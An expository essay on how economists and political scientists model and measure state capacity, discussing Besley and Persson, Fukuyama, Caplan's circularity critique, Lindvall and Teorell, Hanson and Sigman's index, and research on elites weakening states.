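Economists had usually assumed that a government could collect whatever taxes it chose and that courts would enforce every contract. In *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson assumed instead that a government can tax and enforce contracts only as far as earlier governments have invested in the capacity to do so. In their model, war encourages this investment because defence benefits everyone, and other spending that benefits everyone, such as a national health service, could have the same effect.

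Their model has two periods and two groups of citizens, one of which holds power in each period. Fiscal capacity is the highest tax rate the state can enforce. If the government sets a higher rate, people move their business into the informal economy. Legal capacity is the highest level of contract enforcement the state can offer, measured as the probability that a lender can seize the collateral of a borrower who defaults.

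In the first period, the government inherits some of each capacity and sets taxes, enforcement and spending within these limits. It can also invest in more tax officials, judges or property registers, but these add capacity only in the second period. When it decides whether to invest, it does not know who will be in power in that period or how valuable public goods such as defence will be.

Courts matter because some people have better uses for money than others. Income per head in a group is

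Y = [σ(1 + p)(r_H − r_L) + r_L]w

where w is each member's wealth and σ is the share of members who have a good investment project. A good project returns r_H for each unit invested, while other projects and loans return r_L. The level of enforcement, p, is also the fraction of their wealth that people can borrow, since nobody will lend more than they can expect to recover.

Suppose everyone in a group has wealth w = 100. A share σ = 0.3 of them have good projects, which return r_H = 1.5 per unit invested, and the rest earn r_L = 1.1. When p, the fraction of their wealth that people can borrow, is 0.2, someone with a good project can borrow 20 and invest 120. The project returns 180, of which 22 goes to the lender, leaving 158. Everyone else ends up with 110, so average income is 124.4. If better courts raise p to 0.6, the same person can borrow 60 and end up with 174, and average income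 rises to 129.2.

A government that can tax at 10 per cent collects 0.48 from this increase. One that can tax at 30 per cent collects 1.44, so it gains three times as much from improving the courts. Good courts also make a better tax office more worthwhile. Raising the tax rate from 10 to 30 per cent brings in an extra 24.88 when p is 0.2 and 25.84 when p is 0.6. This is why Besley and Persson find that the two capacities are often complements, meaning that more of one increases the return on the other.

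### Who wants a stronger state?

The complementarity holds only if the group in power wants the state to have more revenue later. Besley and Persson assume that each group favours its own members when it governs. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and the ruling group values a pound at 1.5 if it goes to its own members and at 0.5 if it goes to the others. If a pound spent on defence is worth 1.2, the country as a whole would gain. But the ruling group will tax the other group as heavily as it can and give the money to its own members. It will spend money on defence only when a pound spent that way is worth at least 1.5, as it might be under a serious threat of war.

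A group in power must therefore consider what an extra pound of public revenue will be worth to it in the second period. The pound may pay for public goods or for transfers, which the group will receive if it still governs and help to finance if it does not. Besley and Persson show that both groups will invest in both capacities if and only if the expected net value of this extra pound is positive for each. A group that owns 70 per cent of the productive wealth and has an even chance of governing can expect to lose from transfers. It will want a better tax office only if the expected benefit from public goods outweighs this loss. Otherwise it may still pay for courts, which raise its income whoever governs.

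Common interests, such as defence against a shared enemy, make investment in state capacity more attractive because future revenue is more likely to pay for something both groups want. In the model, the expectation of war therefore encourages investment, but a war already under way discourages it because the government needs the money for fighting. In Tilly's account, by contrast, rulers built up their tax administrations without planning to, largely under the pressure of wars they were already fighting. The model leaves out this pressure and the resistance that won concessions from rulers.

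Political stability also encourages investment in state capacity, because a government that expects to stay in power worries less that its opponents will use the tax office against it. Besley and Persson illustrate this with Britain under the Whigs, who dominated Parliament from 1715 to 1759 while taxes rose from 16 to 20 per cent of GDP. They put British taxes at 36 per cent of GDP from 1803 to 1812, well above Tilly's estimate of 24 per cent of national income. Britain also fought major wars under the Whigs, so the example cannot separate the effect of stability from that of war.

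Stability matters less where institutions are inclusive, meaning that they make rulers give more weight to the group out of power. Such rulers spend more on public goods and less on transfers, so both groups have less to fear from losing office. Inclusive institutions therefore raise investment in both legal and fiscal capacity, at least when each group's political power roughly matches its size and wealth. A ruling group that owns a larger share of the wealth tends to invest more in courts and less in taxation.

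In their 2011 book *Pillars of Prosperity*, the two economists used these conditions to distinguish three types of state. In a common-interest state, inclusive institutions or a strong shared need for public goods lead governments to build capacity and spend the revenue on everyone. In a redistributive state, rulers are secure and not constrained by inclusive institutions, so they build capacity and use it largely for their own group. In a weak state, rulers are neither constrained nor secure, and they invest little because their successors might turn the capacity against them.

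This classification separates a state's capacity from what its rulers do with it, much as Skocpol separated capacity from autonomy. But in the model, the state belongs to whichever group is in power and has no officials with goals of their own. This leaves out the career civil servants whom Skocpol and Evans relied on in their explanations. The model also assumes that governments never seize private property, although a state with strong courts and tax offices may be well placed to do so.

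### The evidence across countries

If the same conditions encourage both capacities, countries with long experience of external war should have better tax systems and better courts. Besley and Persson measured the share of years each country spent in external wars from 1816, or from independence if later, to 1975. The average was 3 per cent. They then related this share to later indicators of capacity, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

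| Indicator | Countries | Coefficient on war |
|---|---|---|
| Income taxes as a share of GDP | 103 | 0.579 |
| All taxes as a share of GDP | 103 | 0.555 |
| Private credit as a share of GDP | 93 | 0.510 |
| Ease of access to credit | 122 | 0.647 |
| Investor protection | 120 | 0.029 |

The coefficient for income taxes means that a country that had spent an extra tenth of its history at war scored about 0.06 higher. All the coefficients except the one for investor protection are statistically significant. A longer history of parliamentary democracy was also associated with higher taxes and better investor protection, but not with more private credit.

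Besley and Persson present these results as correlations. They did not control for income, because in their model income both affects capacity and depends on it. When they used income per head as the outcome instead, they found a very similar pattern, so countries with more experience of war also tended to be richer. States that war destroyed are missing from the data, and strong states may have fought more often. Some of the correlations with war also weaken when countries are compared within regions, which suggests that they depend a good deal on the contrast between Western Europe and regions such as Africa.

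The nineteenth-century revenue figures add to these doubts. Besley and Persson obtained similar results when they counted only wars up to 1900, but few of those wars raised revenue in the countries that fought them. The wars may have left behind administrations that governments did not fully use until later, or the countries that fought most may have had some other advantage.

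## How can capacity be measured without counting its results?

Besley and Persson measured fiscal and legal capacity largely by how much tax countries raised and how much their banks lent. A capable state helps increase both, but so does a rich economy. A researcher who infers capacity from these results also cannot then use it to explain them. In *What Is Governance?*, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) looked for measures that avoid this problem. He defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and deliver services, whether or not that government is democratic. He had in mind Mann's infrastructural power more than despotic power.

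Fukuyama deliberately left democracy out of his definition of governance. Development agencies generally hold that democracy and good governance support each other, but he considered this an untested theory, and nobody can test it with a definition of governance that already includes democracy. He also left out the goals of policy. Governance in his sense is how well officials carry out what their political leaders want, so a dictatorship can be better governed than a democracy.

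Few existing indices measured this ability. Political scientists had spent decades studying the spread of democracy and had built many measures of elections, rights and other limits on rulers. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators include a rating for "government effectiveness", but it combines many other indices, and Fukuyama could not tell what the numbers meant. In 2010, China was in the 60th percentile. He thought China managed its national economy almost miraculously well but many of its local governments performed very poorly, so a single figure described neither.

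### Four approaches

One approach is to look at procedures, as Evans and Rauch did with their Weberianness scale. Fukuyama would keep some of Weber's criteria, especially recruitment on merit and technical expertise, but he doubted others. He did not think the American government would improve if it stopped hiring the many officials who spend part of their careers in business or universities. A more basic difficulty is that Weber's list omits the power to enforce a decision, so officials can follow every procedure and still get little done.

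Another approach is to measure an agency's resources and the professional training of its staff, which is what Fukuyama means by capacity. Central banks in developing countries were far better run in the early 2000s than before the debt crises of the 1980s, and he credits this partly to more professional staff. He also hopes that training can serve as a rough guide to honesty, because professions such as medicine teach their members to put others' interests first, though he thinks business schools might be an exception.

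Like Skocpol, he expected capacity to vary within a state, so he wanted figures for each agency. Katherine Bersch, Sérgio Praça and Matthew Taylor compiled them for more than 300 federal agencies in Brazil, but few countries have the data for this.

Although governments exist to provide things like literacy and health, Fukuyama rejected these outputs as measures of capacity, mainly because the state does not produce them alone. The Coleman Report, a study of American education in the 1960s, found that pupils' results depended much more on family and friends than on what the public sector put in. Two states with equally good inspectors may also get different results because one society is better organised to resist inspection. Some outputs are also hard to judge. A court can clear its cases quickly but decide them badly, and a police force can reduce street crime by torturing suspects. Fukuyama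 preferred to treat outputs as something that the quality of a state might explain.

Fukuyama's last approach is to measure bureaucratic autonomy, the discretion that officials have. It falls as politicians issue more numerous and more detailed mandates. A defence ministry has more autonomy if politicians ask it only to buy an advanced fighter aircraft than if they also tell it which districts must get the jobs. This concept of autonomy concerns officials' relations with the politicians above them, while Skocpol's state autonomy concerned the state's relations with social groups. An army that obeys a dictator in every detail may have almost no bureaucratic autonomy even if it belongs to a highly autonomous state.

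### When should officials have more freedom?

Fukuyama expects government to improve as officials gain autonomy, up to a point, and then to get worse. Amtrak, the American passenger railway, had too little autonomy, and he thought it could be profitable if Congress did not make it serve thinly populated places. The armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan had too much, and were so capable and so free of control that they took over foreign policy. The best level of autonomy rises with capacity.

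Suppose two health ministries each need X-ray machines for forty hospitals. In the first, the buyers owe their jobs to the ruling party and know little about medical equipment. If the minister just tells them to equip the hospitals, they can choose a friend's firm and pay double. Requiring them to take the lowest bid for a standard machine makes this harder. The rule does little harm, because these buyers lack the expertise to make a better choice themselves.

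The buyers in the second ministry are engineers and radiographers who know which hospitals have unreliable electricity and which machines local firms can repair. The same rule would force them to buy forty identical machines, some of which would soon stand idle. The second ministry therefore needs looser rules than the first.

For about a decade, international donors had advised developing countries to limit officials' discretion. On Fukuyama's reasoning, this advice suits Nigeria but would harm the United States, whose agencies he judged too constrained. He thought China also needed to reduce its officials' autonomy, but to a level well above Nigeria's. In India, the right reform depended on the agency. The agency that auctioned radio spectrum needed stricter rules after a scandal, while Hyderabad's water authority needed relief from conflicting political mandates.

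Fukuyama supported this framework with examples, and the positions he gave to countries were hypothetical. To find the best level of autonomy, a researcher would also need to know how well agencies perform. Testing his theory would therefore require the outputs that he rejected as measures of the state.

Autonomy and capacity may also affect each other. *Endogenous state capacity*, a post on the Broadstreet blog, discusses the US Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1980s, when its head, Anne Gorsuch Burford, sought to undermine environmental regulation. Such a leader can drive out capable staff who believe in the agency's mission, and enforcement suffered for years after Burford left. The post therefore recommends judging an agency by its legislated mission. If capacity meant carrying out the current leader's wishes, an agency that Burford had weakened might count as highly capable.

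### Private providers and impartial officials

The journal *Governance*, which published Fukuyama's essay, also posted a set of mostly critical replies. Two common complaints, according to *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (Voeten 2013), were that Fukuyama neglected governance by private actors and that he should have started from a view of what good governance should look like.

Thomas Risse, one of the critics, defines governance more broadly. In *Governance Without a State?*, which he edited, the term covers any institutionalised way of making binding rules or providing collective goods. Börzel and Risse later argued that places with weak states can still be well governed by others, such as aid agencies, companies, religious leaders and even rebel groups. This is a fair objection to Fukuyama's use of the word "governance", but it does little to weaken his measures of the state. It also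 gives him another reason to distrust outputs, because a district's vaccination rate is poor evidence about the health ministry if a charity vaccinates the children.

Bo Rothstein, another critic, wanted to make impartiality the standard. In *What Is Quality of Government?*, Rothstein and Teorell had defined quality as the impartiality of the institutions that exercise government authority. In *The Three Worlds of Governance*, Rothstein (2013) pointed out that this definition leaves out efficiency, prosperity and administrative capacity, so researchers can ask whether impartiality leads to them. Fukuyama found much of this persuasive but replied that an impartial state might still be unable to deliver services. Rothstein had argued that impartiality implies enough capacity, but Fukuyama thought Rothstein needed to show this with evidence.

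Rothstein and Fukuyama also disagreed about whether impartiality could serve as a moral standard. Rothstein had questioned whether a state with ruthlessly efficient concentration-camp guards could count as well governed. Fukuyama answered that a guard who kills everyone he is ordered to kill is more impartial than one who spares prisoners for bribes.

About a year later, Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman made the case for measuring outputs. Holt and Manning (2014), in *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality*, sided with Fukuyama but changed his method. They separated the central bodies that manage money, staff and information from the agencies that run schools or inspect food. It is hard to know how much a school contributed to what a child learned, but easier to see whether a finance ministry kept spending within the agreed total. They therefore do count results, but only those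 that central officials largely control.

The World Bank post *How can we measure state capacity?* describes a project that had identified about 100 indicators of state capacity. The project looked for evidence of behaviour because a government can adopt a law limiting its deficit and go on spending much as before. But these indicators are a poor guide to territorial reach, which Soifer considered part of infrastructural power, because a country can have an excellent finance ministry and rural clinics without nurses.

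### The charge of circularity

In *"State Capacity" is Sleight of Hand*, the economist Bryan Caplan parodied the concept with a theory that explains development by "social capacity" and cites a country's achievements as proof that it has plenty. The theory would predict only that good things go together, which everyone already knew. Caplan thought that research on state capacity did much the same. Researchers deny that capacity means big government, and they do not count inefficient government as capable. He felt this came close to saying "good government is good; bad government is bad".

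He also argued that since nobody can observe capacity directly, people who believe in it can explain away any failure. When a government causes a disaster, they can say it lacked capacity. And even if rich countries have better governments, wealth or trust may have produced them.

In *State Capacity and Economic Development* (2020), Vincent Geloso and Alexander Salter make the related argument that few rich societies with weak states survived, because they were tempting targets for their neighbours. Wealth and capacity would then be correlated among the survivors even if capacity had not created the wealth. Ennio Piano is less hostile in *State Capacity and Public Choice*. He complains that scholars often use terms such as "state capacity" casually, and thinks public choice theory, the economic approach to politics, could clarify both the terms and the causal link with development.

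Some research on state capacity can be criticized as circular. Brambor and colleagues note in *The Lay of the Land* that scholars often infer capacity from policy results, and that one of Soifer's measures uses crime and vaccination rates. Others have measured capacity by income per head, which makes it circular to then use capacity to explain prosperity. Skocpol and Finegold's study of the two agencies of 1933 avoids this problem because it did not infer capacity from success.

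### Judging a state by its effects

Several scholars have tried to define capacity in a way that avoids the circularity of inferring it from its results. Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, define it as the strength of the causal relationship between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. A good outcome is therefore not enough to show capacity, because the researcher also has to ask what would have happened without the policy.

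Suppose two countries pass the same law requiring farmers to register their land. Registration rises from 20 to 80 per cent in the first country and from 70 to 85 per cent in the second, and neither figure would have changed without the law. The second country has the better outcome, but its law reached only half of the farmers who had not registered, while the first country's law reached three quarters of them. On this evidence, the first state has more capacity.

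Lindvall and Teorell also use causation to distinguish capacity from autonomy. A state has capacity when it can change what people in society do, and it has autonomy when society cannot change what the state does. Their concept of autonomy is therefore close to Mann's despotic power. They leave aside the relationship between politicians and officials, on which Fukuyama's concept of autonomy depends.

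Their definition answers Caplan's charge in principle, but it is hard to apply. They acknowledge that nobody can observe a causal effect directly and that it is difficult to compare states with very different goals, such as North Korea and Sweden. They suggest measuring the resources that make policies more effective, which are revenue, trained staff and information. But identifying those resources requires first estimating the effects of policies, and a state may waste the resources it has.

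Miguel Centeno, Atul Kohli and Deborah Yashar, in *States in the Developing World* (2017), which they edited with Dinsha Mistree, treat capacity as the organisational competence of the bureaucracy and distinguish it from performance. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building the Government We Need* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that a state may use its capacities poorly. With this distinction, a researcher can find that a competent state performs badly, which Caplan's parody would rule out. But the researcher must be able to judge competence without looking at performance. Otherwise, a defender of the concept can always claim that a failing state had capacity and chose not to use it.

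Neither answer addresses the objection that wealth may produce good government. Researchers need measures that cover a long period to find evidence of which came first.

### What taxes can show

The most common single measure is tax revenue as a share of national income. Every state taxes, and taxing requires information, staff and some means of enforcement. But the share also depends on how much a government wants to collect. The United States raised far more during the two world wars than in peacetime, so its peacetime taxes reflect a preference about the size of government. In Besley and Persson's terms, the share collected shows only that fiscal capacity is at least that high.

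It also matters what a state taxes. Suppose two countries both collect 20 per cent of national income in tax. One relies on income tax and needs reliable records of what millions of people earn, while the other taxes imports and needs customs officers at a few ports. The first state can probably do much more. Revenue from oil or foreign aid requires even less administration. States also differ in how well they spend their money. Fukuyama cites Judith Tendler's work on a poor state in north-eastern Brazil that achieved very good results with few resources.

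### One dimension or three?

Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, combined tax data with other evidence. They started from three kinds of capacity: extractive (raising revenue), coercive (keeping order and controlling territory) and administrative (managing policies and services). Their 21 indicators cover the years 1960 to 2015 and up to 163 countries in a given year. The indicators include the tax share, the proportions of tax that come from income and trade, military spending, the frequency of censuses and the Weberianness scale. They left out school enrolment and infant mortality, partly because a poor figure may reflect a government's priorities rather than its abilities.

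They treated capacity as a hidden quantity that affects all the indicators. In the version with one hidden dimension, each indicator follows the equation

x = c + λy + ε

where x is a country's score on the indicator in a given year and y is its capacity in that year. The constant c and the weight λ differ between indicators, and ε is random error. If a country scores high on most of the heavily weighted indicators, its estimated capacity is high, even when one of them is wrong or missing.

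Hanson and Sigman tried one, two and three hidden dimensions, and only the version with one gave consistent estimates. They concluded that the three kinds of capacity depend on each other so much that researchers can hardly measure them separately. Their result shows at least that these indicators cannot separate them, though better indicators might, especially of coercion. The number of police officers per head had almost no correlation with the final index (0.03), and the number of soldiers had a weak one (0.26), perhaps because weak states expand their forces when in trouble.

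The index does predict some outcomes that it doesn't include. In an earlier experiment, Alberto Chong and colleagues had sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see whether the post office would return them. Among countries with similar incomes, those that scored one point (about one standard deviation) higher on the index returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters.

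Hanson and Sigman also compared capacity scores from 1960, or the earliest year available, with conditions in 2010. After they controlled for initial income, democracy and taxes, each extra point of capacity was associated with about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000. This approach seems to measure capacity before its results. But several of the indicators are expert ratings, and some of the experts rated the 1960s decades later, with hindsight, as did those Evans and Rauch questioned. Hanson and Sigman acknowledge that one commercial rating of bureaucratic quality, which correlates at 0.81 with their index, may partly reflect analysts' impressions of economic success. Because of these ratings, the index may partly measure the results that they tried to exclude.

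The index also needs updating. The copy that the Quality of Government Institute downloaded in November 2025 for its *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index* page had no data after 2015.

### When elites weaken the state

The political scientist Pavithra Suryanarayan, in *State capacity*, adopts Lindvall and Teorell's definition but prefers to measure inputs, such as land registers, censuses and the number of local officials. One method uses the ages that people report to the census. Where the state has given people little reason to know their exact age, many report one ending in zero or five. Larger clusters at these ages show that the state has less reliable information, though they may also reflect how much schooling people have had.

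These measures show that one kind of capacity can grow in a country without the others. Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer found that land registration in Colombia grew rapidly just when conservative elites feared land reform. A register made it easier to tax their land, but it also helped them prove that they owned it. A researcher who measured only information would have concluded that the state was growing stronger, even though taxes might not have risen to match. This does not contradict Hanson and Sigman's finding that states strong in one respect tend to be strong in others, because that is a worldwide tendency to which individual countries can be exceptions.

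Elites may also weaken a state deliberately. In a later post, Suryanarayan describes her study of colonial India around the time of its first elections. In the decade after more people gained the vote, tax avoidance grew and the number of municipal officials fell in districts where high-caste elites were more dominant. Francisco Garfias found that during the Great Depression, Mexico's government redistributed more land and hired more officials where falling commodity prices had weakened landowners.

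Both studies suggest that powerful people may want low state capacity. The insecure rulers in Besley and Persson's model only decline to invest in capacity, but the Indian elites seem to have weakened an administration that already existed.

These conflicts can also affect the measures. Suryanarayan and Steven White found that in the American South after the Civil War, census-takers recorded white residents' ages less accurately in counties with larger Black populations.
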